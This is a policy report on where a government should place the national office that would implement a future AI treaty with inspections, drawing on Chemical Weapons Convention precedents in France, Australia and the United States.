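# Which Government Ministry Should Host the National Authority for an AI Treaty

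## What a treaty's National Authority does and where states have put it

A National Authority is the office that a state designates under a treaty to deal with the treaty's international body and to make sure that people and firms at home comply. The best-known examples are those under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and has been in force since 1997. Many of the chemicals used in these weapons are also used in ordinary products, so the convention opens civilian chemical plants as well as military sites to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each member state needs an office at home that can tell the OPCW what its chemical industry is making and meet the inspectors when they arrive.

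A treaty on advanced AI that sent inspectors into companies would need the same kind of office. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, so any view on where its offices should sit has to be inferred from other fields, of which chemical weapons are the closest. A government would have to choose a host, meaning the ministry or agency in which the National Authority sits and to whose minister or head it answers. For chemicals, states have chosen very different hosts. One put the working office in its defence ministry, while another put it in its health ministry.

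### Why a treaty between states needs an office at home

A treaty binds the states that join it, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no power to fine a pesticide maker. To find out how much of a certain chemical the company made last year, the OPCW has to ask the government, which can answer reliably only if domestic law requires the company to report. Similarly, inspectors hold their right of access against the state, and the company lets them in because domestic law requires it to.

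This gap arises from private ownership. It would hardly matter if the CWC covered only army stockpiles, since a defence minister can order his own depots to open. The OPCW similarly tells governments that national measures are so important because verification under the convention is intrusive and reaches private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities.

Article VII of the CWC requires each member to forbid its people and companies from doing what the convention prohibits, such as making or using chemical weapons. Paragraph 4 requires each member to "designate or establish" a National Authority, through which the OPCW and other members can deal with it, and to notify the OPCW of its choice when the convention enters into force for it.

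Paragraph 4 contains nothing on ministries, staff numbers, budgets or powers. A note accompanying the OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments setting up the office, explains that "designate or establish" means a state may give the task to an existing department or create a new body. Under the note's reading, members have "the widest discretion" over size, structure, composition and mandate.

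An AI treaty would face the same gap, and possibly a wider one. The companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers) are mostly private. Whether a government knows which of them is training what, and on whose hardware, depends on its reporting laws. The treaty's inspectorate, the international body that receives reports and sends inspectors, would at first know only what governments told it.

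### From the company's form to the inspector's visit

The liaison role in paragraph 4 requires an office to have information it can share. The OPCW therefore lists eleven functions that a member state must be able to perform, and most of the work behind them is domestic. They include gathering data on the production, use and trade of certain chemicals, licensing plants, protecting classified information and enforcing the rules.

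A National Authority's main routine task is the declaration, a report of relevant activities and sites that the state collects from firms and sends to the inspectorate. Under the CWC, declarations are due every year and cover both past and anticipated activity. The authority must first find the firms, and the model decree provides for a national registry of them. The convention does not require a registry, but the OPCW recommends one because National Authorities have found it useful to send reminders, including to firms that are close to a reporting threshold and may cross it without noticing. This practice would also suit an AI treaty. If the treaty set its threshold by the amount of computing power used in a training run, the authority would most need contact details for the firms just below it.

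Checking declarations takes more expertise than collecting them. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide with a checklist of obligations and good practice, advises National Authorities to compare what plants and traders report with information from other sources, and to find any discrepancies before the declaration leaves the country. It also advises them to make declared plants keep the records behind their figures for inspectors to use later. An official checking declarations needs to know enough chemistry to notice when a plant's stated output does not fit its purchases. Under an AI treaty, the official would need to be able to tell whether the computing power a developer has declared is plausible for the model it has just released.

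The OPCW notifies the state of an inspection. Under the model decree, the National Authority's staff accompany the inspectors to any place under the state's jurisdiction and help the other agencies involved produce the documents the inspectors ask for. These officials, who can be called a host team, also act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the company. According to the OPCW, members are also obliged to make sure that the affected industry is ready for an inspection. For each plant that handles Schedule 1 chemicals, the convention's most tightly controlled class, the state must also conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets out in advance how inspections at that site will run.

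All of this work requires confidentiality, because the office holds figures that a company would not show a competitor. The model decree makes the office responsible for keeping them secret. A frontier developer would probably have more to lose from a leak than most chemical firms, because much of its commercial value is in its trained model and the methods behind it, which are stored in files that a person could copy.

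A National Authority also coordinates the other government bodies that implement the CWC. The OPCW stresses that there are many of these: customs officers control the trade, police investigate, and emergency services prepare for an attack. In the model decree, the office's secretariat does the coordinating, supervised by a board with members from across the ministries. The board gives the office a role in both legislation and foreign policy. It proposes new laws, reviews draft regulations, gives an opinion on any related international agreement before the government signs it, and helps draft the positions that the state defends at the OPCW.

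Last, the office responds on the state's behalf when the OPCW asks for clarification, and it works with the enforcement agencies when somemay have broken the law. The model decree describes it as the "guarantor" of national implementation and enforcement. The office may be a small unit, but the decree lets it require any person or company to supply any information relevant to the convention.

Two further powers, to issue licences and to appoint national inspectors who visit plants on the state's own behalf, appear in square brackets as options. They are optional because some states already had a licensing system in another ministry and added the convention's requirements to it. In those states, the licensing ministry consults the National Authority before it approves an application. Singapore, by contrast, gave its authority extensive powers. The OPCW suggests other states consider a provision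 in Singapore's law that lets the authority demand papers from the master of a ship carrying listed chemicals through territorial waters, and stop the ship from leaving port until he complies.

### One office, or a desk that passes things on

The OPCW distinguishes two basic designs for a National Authority. A centralised authority carries out every aspect of the convention at home, while a decentralised one acts as a liaison between the OPCW and the departments that implement the convention. Both designs satisfy Article VII(4).

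France shows how far the second design can go. The model decree's notes set out the French arrangement at length, as it stood in 2008:

| French minister | Main duties under the CWC |
|---|---|
| Foreign affairs | Is the National Authority. Sends declarations to the OPCW, signs facility agreements, accepts or rejects individual inspectors, forwards inspection notices and final reports |
| Industry | Compiles declarations and prepares facility agreements for civilian plants, and advises firms on their obligations |
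| Defence | Does the same paperwork for sites under defence control, arranges for inspectors' reception and escort there, and comments on their reports |
| Interior | Collects, stores and declares old chemical munitions |
| Customs | Applies the import and export rules |

In France's split model, the foreign minister signs what other ministers supply and sends it to the OPCW, so one body deals with the inspectorate and another with firms. Each ministry does what it already knows how to do, but the minister who answers to the OPCW for a figure has no staff of his own who checked it. Passing documents between ministries also takes time, and inspectors who are already travelling will not wait. The OPCW's account of the French foreign minister's tasks uses the phrase "without delay" three times, once each for the lists of inspectors, the notices of inspection and the final reports, which suggests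 that the drafters expected delays at these points.

The National Authority's duties and location matter more in states with more to inspect. The OPCW advises that a state with no chemical weapons and little or no declarable industry can manage with one or two people inside an existing ministry. With no plants, there are few forms to check and nobody to prepare for an inspection, so the work is mostly correspondence. A state with a large industry, or with old weapons to destroy, may need a standalone agency.

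Even so, the two people need supporting legislation. Chemicals pass through countries that do not make them, so the OPCW's minimum for a state with no declarable production plants still includes controls on trade in the listed chemicals and criminal penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad.

Frontier AI is more concentrated than the chemical industry. Only a handful of countries have frontier developers, so most members of an AI treaty would probably need a National Authority of only about two officials, which almost any ministry could host. They might still have to report imports of advanced chips, or a data centre that a foreign developer rents. The choice of host would matter most in the few states where the developers and the largest data centres are. Those states would also have the most to lose from a leak and the most influence over whether the treaty worked.

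### Which ministries got the job

Most CWC members have made their National Authority an inter-ministerial body, according to the OPCW. The foreign ministry most often chairs it. In some states the defence or industry ministry does, and in a few the president's office, the health ministry or the environment ministry does.

The model decree's description dates from October 2008 and uses only "most", "some" and "a few" instead of a count by ministry. Many members have little chemical industry, and for them the job is largely correspondence with The Hague, which foreign ministries do anyway. The fact that foreign ministries are the most common host therefore shows that they are a convenient home for a small liaison office, but it is much weaker evidence that they are the right home for an office that must check the figures of a large and technically difficult industry.

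The examples that the OPCW names are more instructive than the ranking, but they need careful reading because one National Authority can involve two ministries. Under the decree's pattern, a board takes decisions and a secretariat does the daily work, and the board's chair can be in a different ministry from the secretariat. The decree leaves both blank for the government to fill in.

France is the clearest case of placing the National Authority in the foreign ministry, since the foreign minister is personally the authority. Portugal's foreign ministry is also its National Authority, but Portugal placed the secretariat in a scientific research institute, which gives the ministry technological and scientific support.

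The OPCW lists Bolivia, Spain and Panama as countries where an existing department hosts the secretariat and other departments support it. The secretariat is in the Ministry of Defence in Bolivia, the Secretariat of Industry and Energy in Spain, and the Ministry of Health in Panama. The OPCW does not record who chairs the board in each country. It also does not name a country that uses its environment ministry, so this report has no confirmed example of that arrangement. Burkina Faso avoided choosing a single ministry by staffing the secretariat with people from all the ministries on the board. Belarus has no secretariat and relies on a commission of experts from the agencies concerned.

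India created its National Authority at the centre of government, under the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the cabinet and coordinates the ministries. One advantage of this placement is that the authority sits outside the departments whose work it has to coordinate. A chemicals ministry may also find it harder to ignore a letter from the cabinet's own staff than one from the foreign ministry. But a cabinet office does not usually employ chemists or run inspections, so it would have to borrow or hire people to do this work.

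Two large arrangements are hard to classify under a single ministry. Australia has a regulator inside its foreign ministry, and in the United States the State Department communicates with the OPCW while the Commerce Department deals with companies.

To judge a host ministry, one has to know who does the checking, inside it or next to it, and this is often more important than the ministry's name. "Foreign ministry" covers both Portugal, where scientists sit in a separate institute, and France, where the industry ministry compiles the civilian declarations. The model decree suggests a board with seats for ten government bodies, from agriculture to customs, and three more for a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association. The decree thus appears to be designed for an office that needs more knowledge than any single ministry holds.

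### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed on statements. Of these, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) comes closest to asking for a treaty with inspections. The Finnish president's office published it on 21 September with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government released it the next day, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The text was still open to new signatures, which may explain the difference.

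The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They ask members of the United Nations only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. By enabling verification, such an institution would play roughly the role that the OPCW plays for chemicals.

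The call implies a domestic office but does not mention one. A government that shares incident reports with other governments must first get them from its companies, and some official has to receive them, check them and decide what to pass on. The signatures do not show which ministry that official would work for. Nearly all the signatories are presidents and prime ministers, though foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

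Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a National Authority for AI would have the most to do in two countries that had not signed.

The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, cites the September call as part of the groundwork and records agreement that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Dutch government republished the text as a diplomatic statement, titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

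*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the call lacks a means of enforcement. This objection bears on the choice of host ministry. When a firm signs a voluntary pledge for itself, no government office is responsible for enforcing it. Under a treaty, the state makes the promise and needs an office with legal powers to keep it.

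Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails it would include. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have grounds for confidence that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

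The third guardrail would call for something like inspectors, though the proposal does not specify whether the experts would be national or international. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists independent verification among Burnham's principles and gives November 2027 as the date of the leaders' summit. It also reports that Burnham thinks the world cannot wait that long to act. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. A G20 compact would very likely be a political commitment and not a treaty, so it would not by itself oblige any state to set up a National Authority.

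Britain's preparations show how quickly the work spreads across government. The prime minister's office made the proposal. The AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models for the government, is to publish details of the proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, will oversee both the opportunities and the risks. All three bodies could claim responsibility for the treaty, as could the diplomats who would negotiate its text.

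Researchers and campaigners have drafted AI treaties, but no government has adopted one, so no state has yet had to choose which office would deal with an inspectorate. Drafters could copy the CWC's solution almost word for word, since Article VII(4) is only two sentences long. It is less clear that they should, because the CWC's freedom to choose any office suited a membership in which many states had little to declare. An AI treaty could keep that freedom for most members but require more of the few with frontier developers, for instance that the office can compel reports and employs people able to check them.

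### Four tests and four possible hosts

The duties above call for different strengths, and a ministry that has one of them may lack another. Four tests separate them.

Expertise means that the host's staff can check a declaration and follow a technical dispute. If a developer and an inspectorate disagree over whether a series of smaller training runs counts as one large run, someone at the host has to understand the argument well enough to know who is right. A host can get this expertise from another body, as Portugal's foreign ministry does from its research institute, but it then depends on that body.

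Legal reach is the host's power to compel reports and entry and to penalise refusal. Of the four strengths, a government can supply this one fastest, because a parliament can give almost any office these powers by statute. But a ministry that has never fined companies will need time to acquire the lawyers, procedures and experience that an agency with a record of fining them already has.

The office also needs industry's trust, so that firms give it accurate information without constant compulsion. The OPCW advises members to ask whether their chemical industry has enough incentive to supply the information that declarations require, which suggests that penalties alone do not ensure accurate declarations. Trust can also go too far. A ministry whose main purpose is to help an industry grow may be popular with firms because it does not check their figures closely.

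Diplomatic accountability is the host's ability to speak for the state abroad and answer for the state's compliance. When an inspectorate asks why a site was missing from a declaration, the reply commits the country. A technical agency may lack both the authority to give that reply and experience in wording it.

Four of the kinds of host used under the CWC are realistic for AI. The first is the foreign ministry, the most common chair for chemicals. The second is a sector regulator, a ministry or agency that already deals with the industry and applies law to it. For AI, this could be a digital ministry, an industry ministry or a market regulator, and the nearest parallel among the cases above is Spain's choice of its industry and energy department. The third is a technical institute, a public body of scientists and engineers that studies or tests the technology, usually without the power to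 issue orders. The fourth is a security agency, which works mainly on defence, intelligence or the protection of computer networks. The chemical precedent is Bolivia's use of its defence ministry.

India placed its authority at the centre of government, an option that can be combined with any of these four. A cabinet office can chair a board whichever ministry houses the secretariat, so it competes with the other hosts mainly over who decides when they disagree, and less over the daily work.

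## Australia: a regulator inside the foreign ministry

In France and Portugal the foreign ministry is the National Authority, but other bodies do much of the technical work. Australia put the technical work inside the ministry. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), part of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), runs the permit system for chemical plants, inspects the plants, compiles the declarations and accompanies the OPCW's inspectors. ASNO does similar work for nuclear material, and the nuclear work came first.

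### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the foreign ministry

Australia ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in January 1973. In 1974 it concluded an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activity to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) in its history of itself, the government set up the Australian Safeguards Office that year to carry out the agreement and placed it inside the Australian Atomic Energy Commission.

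The commission was the government's nuclear research body, so it presumably had staff who knew how to measure and account for nuclear material. It also ran the country's research reactor, which meant the office had to check its own parent agency.

In 1987 Parliament gave the office a legal basis, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act, and created the post of Director of Safeguards. The office moved from Sydney to Canberra in 1990, which ASNO says was meant to integrate it better into national policymaking and administration. It joined DFAT in 1994.

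ASNO gives no reason for the 1994 transfer or for the separation from the commission, so the explanations here are inferences from the order of events. Conflict of interest is the obvious explanation for the separation. Foreign governments have less reason to believe an account of nuclear material if the organisation that uses the material also keeps the records. The transfer to DFAT may have had more to do with timing. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act in February 1994 and Australia ratified the CWC in May, so the government needed a second National Authority in the same year it moved the first. Chemical plants had little to do with atomic energy, but both treaties required declarations, visits by foreign inspectors and constant negotiation, and DFAT already handled the negotiation.

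The new chemical weapons office shared premises with the safeguards office, and the Director of Safeguards headed both. In 1998 the government ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of stations to detect them. Parliament passed a third Act, and the same director took on a third post. On 31 August 1998 the government announced that the three offices would become ASNO.

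### How the office is independent inside a department

ASNO's Director General is a statutory office holder: an Act of Parliament creates the post and gives its holder certain powers directly. According to DFAT's 2026 job notice, *Director General, Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office*, the Governor-General appoints the Director General for up to five years, with an option to extend. The notice describes the role as reporting to the foreign minister, with a "high degree of regulatory independence".

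The Director General reports directly to the minister rather than through the department's most senior official, and produces an annual report for Parliament that is separate from DFAT's. In most other respects ASNO is an ordinary part of the department. Its *Annual Report 2023–24* says that DFAT funds ASNO as a division and publishes its financial statements and personnel information. ASNO's entry in the Australian Government's register of regulators, *Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office*, classes it as "Internal" to the department.

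The law also keeps many decisions in the minister's hands. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's text of the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as amended to 2016, allocates the main powers as follows:

| Power under the chemical weapons Act | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Grant, refuse, vary or revoke a plant's permit | Minister |
| Ask firms for the information that declarations require | Director |
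| Appoint national inspectors, who check plants for compliance | Director |
| Conclude facility agreements with the OPCW | Minister |
| Declare a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation against Australia | Minister |
| Decide which staff make up the chemical weapons office | Minister |
| Write the annual report | Director |
| Put the report before Parliament within 15 sitting days | Minister |

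The minister can delegate any of these powers to the Director, and ASNO confirms that the Director General holds delegated powers as well as statutory ones. On the nuclear side, for example, the Director General, Geoffrey Shaw, issued the permit in March 2024 that allowed a uranium mine in South Australia to resume production. An outsider would see a regulator making its own decisions, but some of those decisions legally belong to the minister, who has delegated them.

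Since March 2025 the minister has also put her expectations of the office in writing. In *Statement of Expectations, February 2026*, Wong (2026) told Shaw that she respects his independence and expects ASNO to regulate its permit holders independently. She also called him "accountable to me" and asked him to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden as part of a government drive to raise productivity. Shaw (2026) accepted all of this eight days later in *Statement of Intent February 2026*.

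An exchange of this kind is public, so anyone can read what the minister asked for. That is harder when a minister presses a regulator by telephone. But the request to lighten the burden on firms came from a foreign minister, who is not responsible for promoting any industry. Moving a regulator out of an industry ministry evidently does not free it from the government's economic policy.

### Permits, declarations and inspections

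ASNO describes its staff as a mix of diplomats, policy experts, communications specialists and people trained in science, engineering and mathematics. Of its seven sections, one implements the CWC, four deal with nuclear safeguards, security and cooperation, one covers the test ban, and one handles communication and governance. Four of the section heads have the title of Dr, including the head of the CWC section, which the OPCW lists as its contact in Australia.

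The office relies on outside experts for some of its technical work. Geoscience Australia, the radiation protection agency and the Australian National University run the country's test-ban monitoring stations. The laboratory that analyses samples to the OPCW's standard belongs to the defence department's science group. ASNO's own staff need to know enough to commission this work and use the results, which is easier for a foreign ministry to achieve than having the expertise to do the work itself.

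Australia's permit system is mainly a way of collecting information. Under the Act, its purpose is to inform the Director about dealings with chemicals that Australia must declare. A plant needs a permit if it is likely to make any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical, or more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year (Schedule 3 is the least tightly controlled of the convention's three lists). The permit covers one year and then renews automatically for four more. Operating without one can lead to five years in prison if Schedule 1 chemicals are involved, and deliberately making a false statement to the office can lead to two. As a milder sanction, the Director may use the report to Parliament to name firms that applied after the deadline.

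ASNO's *Status of CWC implementation in Australia* reports that the office has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995 and found about 150 with relevant facilities. In 2023–24 ASNO regulated about 300 permit holders, nuclear and chemical together. A regulator with so few permit holders can get to know each of them, and ASNO's officials visit sites to explain the rules as well as to check figures.

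Australia has had 72 routine OPCW inspections since the convention took effect in 1997, an average of only two or three a year, according to ASNO's *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2026). ASNO's *The inspection process* explains that the host team and site representatives stay with the inspectors at all times. The Act requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that achieves the purpose of the visit. Anything officials learn during an inspection is confidential unless it was already public or the firm agrees to release it, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for two years.

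Two episodes from the early 2020s illustrate how enforcement works. A Melbourne plant that processed Schedule 2 chemicals kept reporting late, so ASNO used its own power to inspect it. *Output 1.5*, a chapter of ASNO's annual report, records that the plant has reported on time since. The same chapter in an earlier year's report describes a facility that had to amend its past declarations after an OPCW visit. ASNO had presumably sent those declarations to The Hague without noticing the problem. Even with technical staff and few plants to watch, ASNO still needed the international check.

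ASNO has good legal reach for an office in a foreign ministry. It has a permit system, inspectors and criminal penalties behind it, and it can act against a firm without asking another department to do so. Its expertise is also reasonably good, though it has outside help.

### Does the arrangement strengthen Australia's diplomacy?

ASNO claims that its place in the foreign affairs portfolio underpins DFAT's diplomatic work and has contributed to Australia's "substantial international credibility and influence". ASNO is not neutral about its own position, but parts of the claim are easy to believe.

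For example, when one CWC member exports a listed chemical to another, both declare the shipment, and the two declarations often don't match. At an OPCW workshop in South Korea in April 2024, ASNO's officials led a discussion on resolving such discrepancies and then met separately with countries whose figures had differed from Australia's. An official who both knows the data and can speak for the government is useful in that kind of meeting. Under a split model, Australia would have had to send two people, or send one who then reported back to the other.

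Nuclear-powered submarines are a harder case. Australia is acquiring them under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States, and it needs an arrangement that lets the IAEA verify the nuclear fuel without seeing military secrets. No country has done this before. ASNO has led the government's work on the arrangement since May 2023, in talks with the IAEA and both partners. The talks cover both reactor physics and what other countries will accept, so having one office deal with both is an advantage.

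Other evidence weakens the claim. In 1985 Australia convened the first meeting of the Australia Group, a club of states that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and it still chairs the group (Wong, 2025, *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*). Some of the country's standing in this field therefore predates the safeguards office's arrival in DFAT by nine years.

An agency does not have to belong to a foreign ministry to do this kind of diplomacy. ASNO's report for 2023–24 describes safeguards workshops in Papua New Guinea, Timor-Leste, Fiji and Laos. An agency of the US Department of Energy led the workshops, and ASNO staff gave technical presentations. Thailand's nuclear agency organised that year's meeting of the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network, and Indonesia's nuclear regulator presented at it alongside ASNO.

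The arrangement probably helps Australia, mostly by saving time and giving its negotiators access to people who know the subject. The claim that it also gives Australia more credibility and influence is much harder to support. Australia has been active in non-proliferation diplomacy for decades, and no one can know how it would have fared if the same scientists had worked outside the foreign ministry.

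### Would a foreign minister go easy on a breach?

The foreign minister defends Australia's record abroad and also holds powers over the firms that could damage it. If ASNO found that a company had made a banned chemical, the government would have to admit this to the OPCW. A minister about to criticise another country over its chemical weapons might prefer to warn the company privately.

The chemical weapons Act gives the minister discretion over permits and over who runs the chemical weapons office. If a firm breaks a permit condition or is convicted by a court, the minister may revoke the permit but does not have to. The minister could also designate a different official as Director of the office. For the nuclear post, the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987* has sections on ministerial directions and on termination of the appointment. A Director General who wants a second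 term also has a reason to avoid annoying the government.

Still, hiding a breach would take the cooperation of several people. The Director can send inspectors to a plant without the minister's consent. Anyone who finds what they believe to be a chemical weapon must immediately tell the Director or the police, and the police can seize it without a warrant. The Act forbids anyone to use its powers inconsistently with the convention, so a minister who protected an offender to deceive the OPCW would be acting unlawfully. The OPCW's own inspectors may also inspect the plant later. A foreign minister has a selfish reason to be strict, since a breach Australia reports itself is much less embarrassing than one foreign inspectors discover.

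An industry minister would feel a different pressure, because closing a plant means losing jobs and investment, and the owners and workers complain to that minister. A foreign minister hears fewer of these complaints. It is unclear which kind of leniency is worse, but a foreign minister would be tempted only in serious cases, while an industry minister could be tempted every week.

ASNO's record does not show whether it would report a fault that embarrassed the country. The office reported both the plant in Melbourne that was declared late and the amended declarations, but neither embarrassed the country. The published account of the Melbourne inspection gives the city and the type of plant but not the company's name. Reporting minor faults like these is good practice and does the minister no harm.

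The submarine programme will be a better test of ASNO's independence. ASNO must issue permits for the programme and apply safeguards to it, even though it is one of the government's most important defence projects and the foreign minister has publicly supported it. ASNO received extra money for this work in 2023–24, restructured and began recruiting. The Director General's independence will matter a great deal if ASNO ever has to delay a submarine because the paperwork for its fuel is inadequate.

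Statutory independence answers the objection for ordinary enforcement, where the Director can inspect, gather facts and report them to Parliament. It gives much less protection in a serious case, because the minister keeps the decisions with the most diplomatic weight and the department keeps the budget. A government copying the design for AI could close part of this gap by writing a statute that lets the director, not the minister, suspend a developer's permit and that gives the director a longer, non-renewable term. Parliament could also set a separate budget for the office, because a host department that supplies a regulator's staff can take them away without overruling any decision.

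### Two offices for AI, with nothing between them

In December 2025 the Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute in the industry portfolio, with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The institute is advisory, like Britain's larger AI Security Institute, and Australia has no AI-specific regulation for it to apply. Under a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government, Anthropic, a frontier developer, has committed to joint safety evaluations with the institute and its counterparts in the United States, Britain and Japan.

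These details come from *AI needs trust*, an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, on 28 September 2026. It starts from the idea that competing countries will slow AI development only under an agreement, and that no country will keep to the agreement unless it can check on the others. If the agreement capped the computing power a developer could use to train a model, for example, somebody would have to confirm that no developer had exceeded the cap.

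The article argues that Australia is well placed to help because it has no frontier developers. A country that hosts them might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to steal a rival's methods. The same worry about leniency applies to a foreign minister. The article concedes that China would not see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. This is a serious concession because so much depends on those two countries.

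Within Australia, ASNO has expertise in verifying treaties but covers only nuclear and chemical ones, while the AI Safety Institute has expertise in AI but no explicit mandate to verify anything. The article finds that "nothing joins the two" and proposes a research programme that both would help to plan, open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. One subject would be electricity use, since early results suggest that a data centre's pattern of consumption can help to distinguish AI training from other computing.

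The article argues that Canberra already has the political and bureaucratic know-how, but adds that ASNO need not verify AI treaties itself. That caveat is sensible because nuclear accounting deals with material that inspectors can weigh and seal, and ASNO's expertise in it would not help much in a dispute over how a company had counted its training runs.

The Lowy proposal concerns research into verification methods, but Australia would need a National Authority even if it never did that research. Australia has no frontier developers, so its declarations would mostly cover computing sites. According to the article, the country has 160 data centres and 90 more in development. Only some would be large enough to declare, so the office's workload might resemble the one ASNO already has with about 150 chemical organisations.

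Australia could create the office most quickly by passing another Act and giving the Director General another post, as it did in 1994 and 1998. The new Act could adapt the chemical weapons Act's provisions on permits, national inspectors, confidentiality and the annual report. The AI Safety Institute would supply the technical judgement. ASNO already buys in seismic and radionuclide analysis for the test ban from Geoscience Australia, under a five-year memorandum signed in November 2023.

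Two practical problems would remain. ASNO is busy preparing for the submarines, and if the government gave it AI as well without more staff, it would probably do both jobs poorly. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation from companies. Anthropic might be less forthcoming in a joint evaluation if the same people also advised a regulator on whether to penalise it, so the agreement between the two offices would have to specify what information the institute could pass on.

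## United States: the State Department speaks, the Commerce Department inspects

Australia's foreign ministry both negotiates with the OPCW and inspects chemical plants, but the United States split these jobs between two departments. The State Department is the National Authority and deals with the OPCW, while the Commerce Department collects declarations from companies, accompanies the inspectors and applies for a warrant if a company refuses to let them in. This split is relevant to AI because members of Congress have proposed putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department too.

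### How the law divides the work

Congress itself chose the National Authority. Section 6711 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, enacted by the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, requires the president to designate the State Department and makes the Secretary of State the authority's director. State liaises with the OPCW and must coordinate with an interagency group in carrying out the Act. The group includes the secretaries of commerce, defence and energy, the attorney general and any other agency heads the president thinks necessary.

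Congress let the president decide which departments would write the detailed rules. President Clinton did so in Executive Order 13128 of June 1999, which gave Commerce most of the powers that directly affect companies. Commerce writes the rules on declarations and can obtain and execute warrants, suspend a firm's export privileges and restrict chemical imports. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy can all help private sites with their paperwork and prepare them for inspections.

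State kept some control over Commerce. It sets the date by which Commerce must issue the declaration rules, and it must approve them before they are issued, in coordination with the interagency group. State also decides with the group whether disclosing a company's confidential information would be in the national interest. If an investigation points to a possible crime under the ban on chemical weapons, the agency running it must refer the case to the FBI.

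Responsibility also depends on who owns the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for State's chemical weapons rules makes the Defense Department the "lead agency" for its own sites, the Energy Department for its own, including the national laboratories, and Commerce for private ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, Commerce's rules also apply if a private company leases a government site and decides for itself what to do there. An AI treaty would need a similar division. Under the chemical rule, Energy would be responsible for a supercomputer at a national laboratory, and Commerce for a private data centre on leased federal land.

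The Act also protects companies against their own government. No agency may require a firm to waive a constitutional right, such as the right to insist on a warrant, as a condition of a federal contract. If an OPCW inspector's actions amount to taking a company's property without compensation, the company can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. A frontier developer that believed an inspector had stolen a training method would want a provision like this, because it probably could not recover anything from the inspectorate.

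### One inspection, from notice to final report

Suppose a factory uses thiodiglycol, a chemical that goes into ballpoint ink and can also be made into mustard gas. It belongs to Schedule 2, the middle of the convention's three schedules, and a plant that uses more than ten tonnes of it a year is open to inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that carries out the convention, sets out the steps below in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* (version in force in April 2026).

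The OPCW notifies State at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. State then has six hours to send written notice to the owner and the operator, with the names of the inspectors and the OPCW's reason for choosing the site. No inspection can go ahead without this notice. Commerce sends a second notice to the plant's contact person to ask whether the company consents and whether it wants help to prepare. Under the rule, both departments send their notices by fax. If the company has not consented within four hours, Commerce seeks an administrative warrant, a court order that allows a regulatory inspection.

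Commerce may therefore wait up to ten hours to learn whether it has to go to court. That delay is tolerable when the OPCW gives two days' notice, but for a routine inspection of a Schedule 1 plant, the OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice before its inspectors land in the United States.

A Commerce advance team usually arrives near the site a day or two after the OPCW's notice and helps the company free of charge. When the inspectors arrive with the host team, the company briefs them for up to three hours on safety, the site's layout and what it makes there. The inspectors can then tour the plant, take photographs, interview staff and read records, which the company supplies through the host team. They can also ask for samples, under rules that the State Department wrote.

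A Commerce official always leads the host team and decides whether a request to see a building, object or record is reasonable. The inspection can last up to 96 hours, and the leader can agree to extend it after consulting the company.

Within a day of finishing, the inspectors review their written preliminary findings with the host team and the company, and the host team's leader gives the government's official comments. When the OPCW's final report arrives, Commerce forwards it to the company, which has at least seven working days to respond. Commerce considers the response when it writes its own comments, and tells the company what to correct, such as an inaccurate declaration.

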